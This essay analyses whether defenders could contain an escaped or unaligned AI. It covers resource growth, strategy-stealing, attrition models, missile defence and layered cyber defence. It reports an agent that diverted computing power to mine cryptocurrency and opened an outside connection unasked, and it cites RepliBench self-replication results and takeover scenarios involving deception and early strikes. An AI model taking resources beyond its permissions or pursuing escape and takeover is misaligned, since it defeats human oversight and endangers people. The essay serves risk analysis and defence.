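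Historians dispute that a handful of Spaniards defeated an empire on their own. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* shows that the Spanish relied heavily on black and native allies, who vastly outnumbered them. Native people saw the conquest as a civil war among themselves, with the Spaniards in an important but secondary role. This is hardly a fringe view, and a review of the book in Times Higher Education, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), complains that earlier historians had already debunked much of what Restall attacks.

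Kokotajlo's own figures support the historians on numbers. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies fought 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, so the two armies may have been roughly equal. Cortés started with a tiny share of the region's resources, but by the last battle he had gained a much larger one by persuading other people to fight. Kokotajlo counts this in favour of his view, since an AI could also win by advising one human faction against another. The Spanish later betrayed their allies and ruled over them. But if Restall is right about who was using whom, the fall of the Aztecs is weaker evidence that a few clever outsiders can direct a war.

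Commenters on the essay argued that epidemics had weakened American societies. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Tenochtitlán only after Cortés had fled it, that it also struck his allies, and that plague played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso wanted only ports, didn't try to overthrow the empires behind them, and had more support from home. Both empires that fell had suffered plague and internal conflict, so the cases are weaker evidence about an attack on a healthy and united society.

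Cortés's conquest still shows a weakness in a defence that counts only unmobilised resources, because he used armies that other people had already raised. Similarly, occupying every asteroid would not stop an AI that won over a general or a government.

### Dominating the world and destroying it

EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the domination such an advantage implies may be much harder to achieve than destruction or the threat of it, perhaps because the dominant actor must be safe from every existing and future attack. Barten's laser and meteorite are weapons of destruction, and an attacker could kill everyone with one of them without achieving domination. His "if" clause therefore sets a stronger condition than his examples require.

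*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) introduces a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which an AI has if it can pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious global harm with ten million or more deaths. The paper also explains why an AI might act before it can dominate. If two AIs could each take over the world given enough time to prepare, the longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first. Striking early may therefore be the better choice, even with a slim chance of success. In a multipolar world, an attack could thus come long before anyone has mobilised much of the solar system.

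Killing everyone is much harder than killing ten million people. In May 2025 the research institute RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, pathogens or greenhouse gases. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that there is no scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so adaptable, numerous and dispersed.

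The hypothesis held up for nuclear weapons. Vermeer's team expects that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. That comparison gives some support to Barten's choice of a meteorite as a weapon from which nobody could recover.

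Pathogens are a more plausible threat. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. The team thinks a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality could probably be designed, but the attacker would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that the researchers couldn't determine whether extinction by this route was likely and couldn't rule it out. The researchers add that a less lethal pathogen might be enough if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres.

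Greenhouse gases came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a few hundred megatons of these gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and that people make a greater mass of plastic every year. According to the study, this is a true extinction threat, but it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. An attacker would need to run a large chemical industry and hide its purpose from international monitors.

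The three routes require access to things that already exist on Earth and enough secrecy to use them, rather than resources from space or half of the world's output. The study lists four capabilities that an AI would need to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. The last would take resources, because power stations and data centres would stop as society collapsed. The AI would also need its own machines to find the survivors, and many more to keep running afterwards. Barten's weapons would kill everyone at once, so the AI would not have to search for survivors, but they would require a great deal of industry in space.

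The Existential Risk Observatory replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control, and that it could then cause extinction by any means and at any speed. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. On this view, taking control would take fewer resources than killing everyone outright.

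The example shows that people often give up long before an enemy has killed most of them. But 0.01% is the share of the population who died, which is a poor measure of the resources behind the threat. Germany had a large army in the country and could have bombed other cities. It also controlled only part of the world, and other powers later drove it out. Frightening one government into surrender is much easier than holding the whole planet against everyone who might resist.

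### When resources decide the outcome

An overwhelming share of resources could let an attacker dominate if nobody else can copy its technology, interrupt its building or deter it from using what it builds. An attacker alone in a vast solar system might meet those conditions. They are harder to meet on Earth, where the attacker has to start with a majority of resources, or grow many times faster than everyone else, while its rivals watch.

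An attacker can seize power without a large share of resources by recruiting, deceiving or stealing from people who already have them. But it would probably need a large share to keep power over the world. A conqueror who left most of the solar system untouched would be exposed to the next challenger, and would itself have to meet Barten's requirement.

An attacker does not need a large share of resources to kill very large numbers of people, and having one does not guarantee success. An attacker who knows what to make might need only a laboratory or a hidden chemical industry, and a much richer attacker could still fail if someone discovered its plans in time. Barten's "if" clause is therefore most plausible for the attacker in his own example, who has time, distance and no competition.

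## How fast could an attacker gain resources, and would defenders keep up?

An escaped AI would start with almost nothing, while its opponents would own nearly all of the world's factories, power stations and computers. Barten's scenario works only if the AI overtakes them, at least in space, before they react. Whether it could do so depends on how quickly each side can gain resources, and on whether the defenders are able and willing to do what the attacker does.

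### Can the richer side copy the poorer one?

In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that defenders with most of the resources could probably keep them. His premise, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption, is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources can use an equivalent one. Suppose the AI controls 1% of all resources and humans control 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could copy what the AI does. Each group would end up with about as much influence as the AI, so humanity would keep about 99% of the influence.

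His main reason is that most ways of gathering resources work regardless of what the resources are for. A plan for making money, for example, works equally well for anyone. People can even acquire flexible influence before they know what they want to use it for in the long run.

Christiano offered this as a plausible default and listed ways it could fail. The most obvious is that people may not know how to align AI as capable as the unaligned kind, in which case they can't copy what it does. (Barten assumes the defenders have aligned superintelligence, so this problem doesn't arise in his argument.) Humans are also fragile, so an AI that doesn't need to breathe or eat can threaten to make the Earth uninhabitable, and humans can't make the same threat back. And many people care more about living well now than about influence in the distant future, so they may spend resources that an AI would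 invest.

Christiano thought this last difference might give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. That is right if people set aside part of their wealth once to enjoy and let the rest grow at full speed. Setting aside half would put them one doubling behind. But if they consume half of what they produce every year, their wealth grows more slowly, and an opponent that reinvests more eventually overtakes them.

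A critic of the assumption raised a problem closer to Barten's. The critic argued that an aligned AI that respects its user's wishes will do so even when the user is mistaken, for example about which resources matter, and that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that he meant AI that serves what its user would want on reflection, which would include gaining influence and staying in control of it. Barten's defensive AI is more limited. If its mandate rules out mining asteroids, it won't mine them, even if its owners might later wish it had. Defenders could therefore fail to keep up, as Barten argues, even if Christiano is right that they can.

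### Law and scruple

Barten and Martin describe AI security companies, police forces and armies that all have to obey the law, while an attacker can steal, hack and trespass. They also describe two kinds of defensive AI with more freedom. An AI that works for a security service could act in secret at home or abroad, though discovery might lead to war. An AI that has taken over the functions of a state, or closely advises its leader, could do anything the constitution allows. Developers might therefore hand their AI to a government to give the AI more freedom to act.

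Whether defenders can act also depends on the attacking AI's owner. If an AI has escaped, its owner will presumably let others stop it. But some owners may want their AI to take over because they think it would run the world better, and others may not see that it is dangerous. In either case, perhaps only the police could lawfully act, and only after the AI broke a law on their territory. An AI that gained power purely by persuasion might never give them legal grounds to act.

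Barten and Martin think the legal limits on defensive AI are fairly firm. The more powerful an AI is, the more people would object to its breaking the law, and in an extreme case it might have to take over the world to get away with even a small breach. Parliaments could loosen the rules for defensive AI, but looser rules might themselves threaten citizens and would be hard to pass unless the public understood the danger.

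These limits probably hinder defenders more in a fight than in a race to grow. On Earth an attacker would mostly steal from the defenders, who need only prevent the theft, not copy it. Theft is also a poor way to keep growing, because an AI that empties one bank account then has to find another. Sustained growth means building things, which is mostly legal. Defenders can build openly with lawful money, staff and state help, while an attacker on Earth has to hide who owns every machine. The laws that would slow defenders most are probably ordinary ones on planning, pollution and safety, which an attacker can ignore once it is out of the law's reach.

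Seth Herd, who doubted that Barten and Martin's defences would hold for long, worries more that a bad actor would be the first to pursue exponential growth without restraint. He expects this because better people in charge of AGI would be reluctant to turn the Moon, let alone the Earth, into military industry, and to upset the world's balance of power. He argues that an actor who can hide self-replicating factories can amass resources exponentially, which almost completely changes the logic of earlier conflicts. He also thinks attackers have a physical advantage, because releasing a lot of energy is fairly easy and building anything that can withstand it is very hard.

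Someone replied to Herd that defenders can also grow exponentially, so the balance with attackers need not change, and that everyone else would probably have AGI too. Herd agreed that the real dynamics are more complicated and that nobody knows how they would turn out. Both may be right, because Herd's point was about what defenders would choose to do and the reply was about what they could do. How much defenders' reluctance matters depends on how long they can delay and still defend themselves.

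### How long a lead lasts

Simple arithmetic gives a first answer. Let the defenders start with Q times the attacker's resources. If the attacker's resources double every a years and the defenders' every d years, then after t years the attacker has grown by a factor of 2^(t/a) and the defenders by 2^(t/d). The attacker draws level when the first factor is Q times the second, which happens at

t = log₂(Q)/(1/a − 1/d).

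The top of the fraction is the number of doublings by which the attacker is behind, and the bottom is the number it gains on the defenders each year. A thousandfold lead is about ten doublings. If the defenders double every year and the attacker every month, the attacker gains 11 doublings a year and catches up in about 11 months. If the attacker doubles every six months, catching up takes ten years. If both sides double at the same rate, the attacker never catches up, and the defenders keep their share as Christiano expected.

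The defenders' time depends on the logarithm of Q, so a millionfold lead lasts only twice as long as a thousandfold one. The cost-exchange ratio k also enters through the logarithm, with Q/k replacing Q, because the attacker needs 1/k of the defenders' resources to win. In the 11-month example, the defenders would have about seven months if k were 10 and between 14 and 15 months if k were 0.1. This hundredfold difference in k changes the time by a little over seven months, whereas the defenders would have more than three years if the attacker's resources doubled quarterly instead of monthly.

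Barten and Martin propose that aligned AI should occupy economic niches first. The benefit is small if this only makes the attacker start poorer. With the same growth rates, cutting its starting resources to a tenth would delay it by less than four months. Occupation helps much more if it slows the attacker's growth, for example because established firms already control the suppliers, customers and land it would need. That seems plausible for legal business on Earth, but occupying today's economy would not stop an attacker from using an asteroid's resources.

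Barten and Martin also point out that people and companies across the global economy already try to fill every profitable niche, so a deliberate effort might add little. They think preventing AIs from colluding could be more useful. If the AIs that run the economy cooperated with the attacker, filling the niches would have given the attacker control of the economy. They suggest cutting off or guarding communication between AIs, or developing AI that is inherently unable to collude, but they don't explain how to build such AI.

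The formula also assumes constant doubling times, no shortage of materials and no interference. Growth that speeds up with size, as in Davidson's model, would favour whoever is larger. A new attacker might also take a long time to get started, because one factory can't make all its own parts.

### How fast could industry double?

A formula can assume monthly doubling, but today's economy takes more than 20 years to double. Forethought's researchers use the term "industrial explosion" for the much faster growth that might follow once AI can direct and eventually do physical work. In the conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill divide it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines build copies of themselves, and finally factories assemble products with atomic precision. They discuss the case for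 economies that double every week and the limits natural resources would set. Doubling that fast would presumably happen in the later phases, which depend on technology nobody has yet.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) gives a more careful estimate for machines like today's. Binder, who investigates AI risk for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds. He assumed that robots and computer chips replace all human labour, and calculated that if such an economy reinvested everything, it could at most double its output roughly every year. Tables for other rich countries gave similar results.

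Growth would be faster than it is now mainly because more output would be reinvested. People now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of what they invest only replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories are no use without extra workers. If factories can make robot workers, almost all output can go into more factories. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change Binder's result. Allowing for construction time, the economy would still double in well under two years. If it stopped burning fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

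Binder calls the estimate conservative because it assumes no new technology and uses production methods designed around human workers. But the first doubling would be much slower, because few autonomous robots exist today and the machine tools for making more are scarce. He estimates that total output would take several years to double, and that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* also describes a slow start. Robot production now doubles about every three years on average, and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that give a robot's joints their strength and accuracy, currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, which is about 30 times present output. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise.

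These early shortages would hurt an attacker more than the defenders, who already own the machine tools and can outbid it for new ones. Tasks that robots can't do would also hurt the attacker more. Binder points out that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do it. An escaped AI on an asteroid would have no such people, so it would have to automate that last task before it could expand at all, or hire and deceive humans whom the police could still reach.

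The table shows how long a lead would last under several combinations of growth rates. The first column of results assumes a thousandfold lead. The other two use Davidson's estimate of $400 trillion for the world's physical capital and assume that defenders start with all of it.

| Doubling time of attacker and defenders | Thousandfold lead | Attacker starts with $1 billion | Attacker starts with $1 million |
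|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month and 1 year | 11 months | 20 months | 31 months |
| 6 months and 1 year | 10 years | 19 years | 29 years |
| 1 year and 20 months | 25 years | 47 years | 71 years |
| 1 year and 23 years | 10 years | 19 years | 30 years |

The 20-month doubling time is Binder's estimate for an automated economy that reinvests half its output. If defenders grow at that rate and an attacker with the same technology reinvests everything, the attacker would take 25 years to erase a thousandfold lead. By then the attacker would have grown about 30-millionfold, and there is room for that much growth only in space. Defenders who refused to automate would keep growing at the present 3% a year, doubling every 23 years. They would lose a thousandfold lead in ten years to an attacker using machines no better than those in Binder's tables.

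Only the attacker whose resources double monthly could catch up within a year or so, and it would need much better technology than the defenders have, or technology that they have but choose not to use. If weekly or monthly doubling becomes possible, the defenders' AIs should be able to discover how to do it too, unless the attacker is well ahead in science. Barten's scenario doesn't require such a lead, but the defenders would have to leave space alone for a long time, and how long depends on the technology.

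On Earth, defenders would also have some warning. An attacker that starts with $1 million and doubles its resources monthly, while everyone else doubles theirs yearly, would take about two years to reach 1% of the defenders' size and about seven more months to catch up. During those seven months, it would own an industrial base at least as large as that of a fair-sized country. Governments would find that hard to miss, but they would have to act much faster than they usually do. An attacker in space could be harder to detect and harder to reach.

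### How long can defenders hesitate?

The value of a head start also depends on the doubling time. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Suppose defenders with a thousandfold lead stop growing for two years, out of the kind of scruple Herd describes, while the attacker doubles every year. They would still have 250 times its resources, and would keep that lead if they then grew as fast as the attacker. If they never resumed growing, the attacker would catch up after about ten doublings in total, which would take ten years at Binder's rate, ten months with monthly doubling, or ten weeks with weekly doubling. Ten years is probably long enough for people to change a law or a treaty, even if they find the idea frightening, but ten weeks isn't.

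Binder also doubts that everyone would hold back. He argues that regulation would slow an industrial explosion, but that the potential profits are huge and almost any country could host the factories. A US state that banned the robots would lose the business to its neighbours, and if the United States gave them up while China did not, China would soon have far more industry. Even if the two countries agreed to give them up, they would still have to stop every other country from using them.

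This counts against the idea that defenders would be timid, at least on Earth, where fear of a rival gives each government a strong reason to expand. Less reassuringly, Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in the industrial explosion, so that one of them could achieve industrial dominance even if a rival built AGI first. On this view, Herd's first mover is more likely to be a government than a fugitive AI, since a government already has land, mines, power stations and an army to protect them. Competition on Earth doesn't guarantee that anyone will occupy space, but it would give the competitors the factories they need to follow an attacker there.

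### What AI systems can obtain today

An escaped AI would have to keep itself running without its developers' help long before it could build factories. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this with RepliBench, a set of tasks covering four capabilities that AISI thinks an AI would need to copy itself and survive outside its developers' control: obtaining its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model), getting money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and staying on them.

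In early 2023, the best model succeeded at less than 5% of the 11 RepliBench evaluations that AISI tracks over time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded at more than 60%. They did best at obtaining computing power and money, the abilities most relevant to this section, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access. AISI used simplified tasks in controlled environments, and judged the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the whole sequence undetected. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in reality, or that it would try.

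AISI reported these results in December 2025 (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), which is a long time ago in this field, so newer models would probably score higher. Even so, a review from October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), still rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It relies on two studies from 2025. One found weak signs that AI could replicate, and the other, the original RepliBench paper, found that the models of the time fell short. Neither showed an AI replicating for long without human help while acquiring resources and evading detection. The reviewers think there is still a substantial gap between doing these tasks separately and doing them together over a long period.

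At least one AI agent has also taken resources outside replication tests. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that an agent built by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer, both without being asked.

The incident makes one part of the scenario more believable, because it shows that AI can take resources without permission and without a human attacker behind it. But those resources were computers that other people owned, powered and could switch off. An AI could perhaps copy itself across such machines much faster than once a month, but only until it ran out of machines it could break into. Such copying also adds nothing to the world's stock of chips or power stations, so it isn't the growth that the formula describes.

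To control industry, though, the AI would need mines, refineries, machine tools and power, and robots or willing people to maintain it all. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world now makes fewer than 20,000 humanoid robots a year. Binder, who expects an industrial explosion once AGI arrives, wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to AGI. He compared watching an AI model run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand, and said he had failed to automate his own job.

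## Must a defender spend as much as the attacker?

In the break-even formula, the share of resources that defenders need depends only on the cost-exchange ratio k. Nobody has measured k for a war between superintelligences, but models and cost estimates exist for several kinds of attack that are already possible. Their values for k range from above 70, for one proposed missile shield, to practically zero, for a good cipher. So defenders don't always have to match the attacker's spending, though in some domains they have to exceed it many times over.

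### Numbers and concentration

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two simple laws of attrition in battle. His linear law describes fighting that consists of duels, as when soldiers with swords meet in a narrow pass. Only those at the front can fight, so if the two sides are equally skilled, they lose soldiers at the same rate. If 100 attackers meet 60 defenders, the attackers win with 40 left.

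The square law describes fighting at a distance, where everyone can shoot at everyone. If x attackers face y equally good defenders, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are firing at it:

dx/dt = −cy and dy/dt = −cx,

where c is the rate at which one soldier disables enemies. It follows that x² − y² stays constant during the battle. The 100 attackers now beat the 60 defenders with √(100² − 60²) = 80 left, twice as many as before, because the larger side also shoots faster and soon has few enemies shooting back.

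Better soldiers can make up for small numbers, but less easily under the square law. To hold out at half the attacker's strength, each defender must be twice as effective in duels and four times as effective in a shooting battle. Military planners use a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at a given point to break through, so k is about a third there. A defender behind cover is then worth three attackers under the linear law and nine under the square law.

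Under the square law, defenders need much larger numbers if they split up. Suppose 100 attackers meet separate, equal-sized groups of defenders one at a time, and both sides fight equally well. Each group of y defenders reduces the square of the attackers' number, which starts at 10,000, by y². Four groups therefore need 50 defenders each, or 200 in all. A hundred groups need ten each, or 1,000 in all, which makes k equal to 10. Under the linear law, 100 defenders would be enough however they divided themselves. Real battles rarely fit either law closely, but a defensive AI that has to guard every city and power station may be in a position similar to that of the hundred groups, unless its forces can reach each other in time.

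### When both sides spend more

Under both of Lanchester's laws, k is the same whether hundreds or millions fight. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe explain in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* why k might instead change with the size of the forces. In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several points along a border, and the defenders don't know which. Only a limited number of troops can be useful at any one point.

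Suppose an attacker can strike any of ten points, each with room for 100 attackers, and each defender cancels out two attackers. If each side has 100 troops, the defender posts ten at every point. The attacker sends all 100 to one point, loses 20 and gets 80 through. If each side has 200 or 300 troops, 120 attackers get through. With 400 troops each, 80 get through. With 500 each, none do, because the 50 defenders at each point cancel out all 100 attackers who fit there.

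The defenders need those 500 troops even to stop an attacker with 100, so k is 5. But the same 500 can stop an attacker with 1,000, which lowers k to 0.5. The model covers only one round of fighting, so it leaves out an attacker with enough troops for a second wave. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect longer conflicts to follow the same pattern, but they haven't explored this in depth.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border. Cost seems to have been a large part of why France didn't extend the line along the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, the French defence might have done better. They also cite work on Lanchester's laws suggesting that defence is harder in conflicts between small societies, such as groups of hunter-gatherers, than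 in conflicts between countries.

Defenders gain from higher spending on both sides only if there are a limited number of ways in and they can cover each one well enough. Barten imagines an attacker with enormous resources, but where these conditions hold, extra resources would do that attacker little good beyond a certain point. Defenders fare worse when every unit the attacker adds is a new threat that they have to deal with separately.

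### Missile defence

Missiles appear to be one of the bad cases. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model in which the defenders share their interceptors equally among the incoming missiles. If A missiles face D interceptors, and each interceptor hits its missile with probability r, the expected number that get through is

A(1 − r)^(D/A).

If defenders fire two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor is 80% reliable, 4% of the missiles get through. On average, that is 0.4 missiles in an attack with ten, but 40 in an attack with a thousand at the same ratio of interceptors to missiles. In theory, the defenders could fire interceptors so densely that no missile could pass, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is feasible, because the interceptors would interfere with and destroy each other.

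The number of nuclear missiles that get through matters more than the percentage, because a single warhead over a major American city could kill a million people. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) points out that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect.

The table shows how many interceptors defenders need per warhead for a 99% chance of stopping every warhead. If each interceptor has reliability r, the probability that all n interceptors fired at a warhead miss is (1 − r)ⁿ. The reliabilities of 80% and 90% come from claims about Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, as reported in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*. These figures are generous for intercontinental missiles, which are much harder to stop.

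| Reliability of one interceptor | 1 warhead | 10 warheads | 1,000 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 80% | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 90% | 2 | 3 | 5 |

If an interceptor costs as much as a warhead plus its share of the missile, the numbers in the table are values of k. They grow slowly with the size of the attack. They hold only if interceptors miss independently of each other. If there is a 5% chance that one trick fools all of them, no number of interceptors can bring the risk below 5%. If every warhead flies with nine decoys that look exactly like it, the defenders have to shoot at ten objects for each warhead and need about ten times as many interceptors.

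American officials worried about this sort of arithmetic in the 1980s, when President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet missiles. In 1985 his adviser Paul Nitze set three tests for the shield. It had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost effective at the margin". The last test meant that adding defence had to be cheap enough to leave the other side with "no incentive to add additional offensive capability to overcome the defense" (quoted in Costlow, *A Curious Criterion*, 2022). In other words, k had to be below one for the next missile, whatever the system had already cost. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (State Department, 1985) argued that a shield that failed this test would encourage the Soviet Union to build more missiles, while a fragile one would tempt it to strike first in a crisis.

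Nitze later wrote that he didn't think American technology could meet the test at the time. One Soviet source put the cost of effective countermeasures at 1 to 2% of the cost of the shield, which would make k between 50 and 100. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* reported this claim and called it perhaps the most extreme of its kind. The paper argued that costs change with technology, and that the cost-exchange ratio was no longer a good reason to oppose the shield.

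The technology has changed since, but the ratio still looks terrible. The United States is planning a missile shield that President Trump calls Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, calculates in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) that a system with broadly the capabilities he ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The largest part is a fleet of satellites that ram missiles in their first three to five minutes of flight, before they can release warheads and decoys.

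CBO's fleet of 7,800 satellites is designed to engage just ten missiles launched almost simultaneously, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. It has to be this large because satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment most are over the wrong part of the world. Each lasts about five years, so the operator would have to launch nearly 1,600 replacements a year. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* puts the 20-year cost of this layer at $743 billion.

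That is 780 satellites and about $74 billion for each missile they could engage. Even if an intercontinental missile cost $1 billion, which is surely too high, k would be about 74, and the break-even formula would put the defenders' share at nearly 99%. This is an average, while Nitze's test concerns the cost of stopping the next missile. But an attacker who fired 20 missiles at once from the same area would presumably force the defenders to build about twice as many satellites.

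General Michael Guetlein, the head of the Golden Dome programme, rejects such estimates. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that he told lawmakers that outside groups take the cost of an older system and multiply it, while his programme concentrates on keeping costs down. CBO accepts that it can't estimate the cost of the real system, because the Department of Defense has published so few details. Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reports that Guetlein has also said the satellites might not be part of the final design. Dropping them would save most of the money, but the defenders would then have to distinguish warheads from decoys. If the satellites were kept at a tenth of CBO's price, k would still be about 7.

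Independent analysts reach similar conclusions. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that such a fleet would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat and the design, and would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars upfront. They add that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures. The American Physical Society group considered only North Korea, a much weaker opponent, and still expects American defences to have little capability against it for the next 15 years. The United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defence over more than 65 years, but the group believes that no system it has produced has been shown to work against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles.

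Costlow, a former Pentagon official who worked on missile defence policy, objects to the criterion itself, pointing out that nobody applies it to other weapons. An American aircraft carrier costs about $13 billion, and a weapon that could sink it surely costs far less, yet the US Navy keeps building carriers. Applying the criterion also means assuming that the enemy knows the true ratio, wants to spend enough to beat the defence and can afford to. If the United States stopped ten North Korean warheads headed for its cities, no sensible person would complain that the interceptors had cost more than the missiles.

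He is right about North Korea. A defender who is a thousand times richer than the attacker can accept a k of 74, and should if the alternative is losing a city. The criterion's weak point is its assumption that the enemy can afford to keep adding missiles, but that assumption holds for Barten's attacker, which can draw on all the unmobilised resources. Whether defence against that attacker is possible depends on k.

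New weapons could also improve the ratio. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss swarms of cheap armed drones, which defenders might meet with swarms of their own. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate closely and each take on several attackers in turn, so they might be able to fill the air around a target in a way interceptor missiles can't. Larger swarms would then help the attacker at first and the defender later, as in the invasion model. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain.

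### Software

An attack on a computer often starts from a flaw that the software's defenders don't know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe model the search for such flaws by assuming that each side finds them at random. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one, the defenders will probably have found a different one, so the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each side finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds nine, the average falls back to 0.9, and if the defenders find all ten, it is zero.

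AI that searches for flaws could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. The model leaves out new flaws. Programmers add these all the time, so defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear. The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defenders because they can fix what the attacker has found.

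One flaw is seldom enough, though, because an intruder usually has to get past several protections. If each layer in Lohn's model of layered defences stops nine in ten of the attempts that reach it, six layers let through one attempt in a million on average. An attacker who makes a million attempts then has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. With nine layers, that chance falls to 0.1%, and the attacker would need a billion attempts to raise it back to 63%. Adding three layers to the original six therefore offsets a thousandfold increase in attempts.

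This again depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose one attempt in a million gets past all of them at once, perhaps by using an administrator's stolen password. An attacker who makes a million attempts will then get in at least 63% of the time, whether there are nine layers or nine hundred.

The attempts also have to be independent, and at present they often aren't. A computer worm tries the same technique on every machine, so its attacks on a given target usually all fail or all succeed. Lohn expects that AI could make such mass attacks more varied. His formula therefore describes attacks more dangerous than today's worms, and the defence still does well against them.

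Layered defence does much worse against Lohn's attackers who learn, because they never have to break the same layer twice. They can work through the layers one at a time, so nine layers that would have taken about a billion independent attempts take about 81. If the defence never detected any of these attempts, the attackers would be certain to get through eventually.

Detection makes up for some of this. If the defenders notice 5% of attempts, a campaign of 81 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of getting through unseen. That would be good enough against one campaign but not against a million. To keep the risk at 0.1% against a million campaigns, the defenders would need 45 layers instead of nine, or 22 if they noticed 10% of attempts. This is still a modest increase for so many attacks, though even 22 independent layers of security might seriously slow a company's work.

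Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might be listening, but copies of a single AI would have less reason to keep secrets from one another. On the other hand, he ignores that a repair made after one attack also protects against every other attacker using the same flaw.

Speed changes a single attack's chance of success only if one side gains more of it than the other. In a version of the model where defenders notice intruders at a steady rate, making both sides ten times faster leaves that chance unchanged, although the attacker can fit in more attacks. If the two sides start evenly matched and the number of attacks doubles, one extra layer compensates. If attackers become twice as fast while detection stays the same, defenders need twice as many layers. A superintelligent attacker would presumably seek this speed advantage, and a defensive AI that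 has to wait for human approval would make it easier to gain. But defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by locking accounts after failed logins.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AI has so far helped cyber defenders on balance but may stop doing so as it becomes more expensive to run. Older automated security tools took little computing power, so defenders could use them everywhere. The best AI increasingly needs a lot of computing power each time someone uses it (the inference cost). Defenders may be unable to afford this for all their systems, while attackers can concentrate their spending on one target.

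Suppose a thorough AI search of one program costs $10,000 and a hospital runs 500 programs. Searching them all would cost the hospital $5 million, while an attacker could search just one for $10,000, so k could be as high as 500. But if the hospital finds and fixes a flaw, the repair works against every attacker. If 500 attackers each paid for their own search, together they would have spent as much as the hospital. Hospitals that use the same programs can also share the cost. The danger that CNAS describes is therefore greatest for unusual software that only its owner has a reason to check, and smallest for widely used software.

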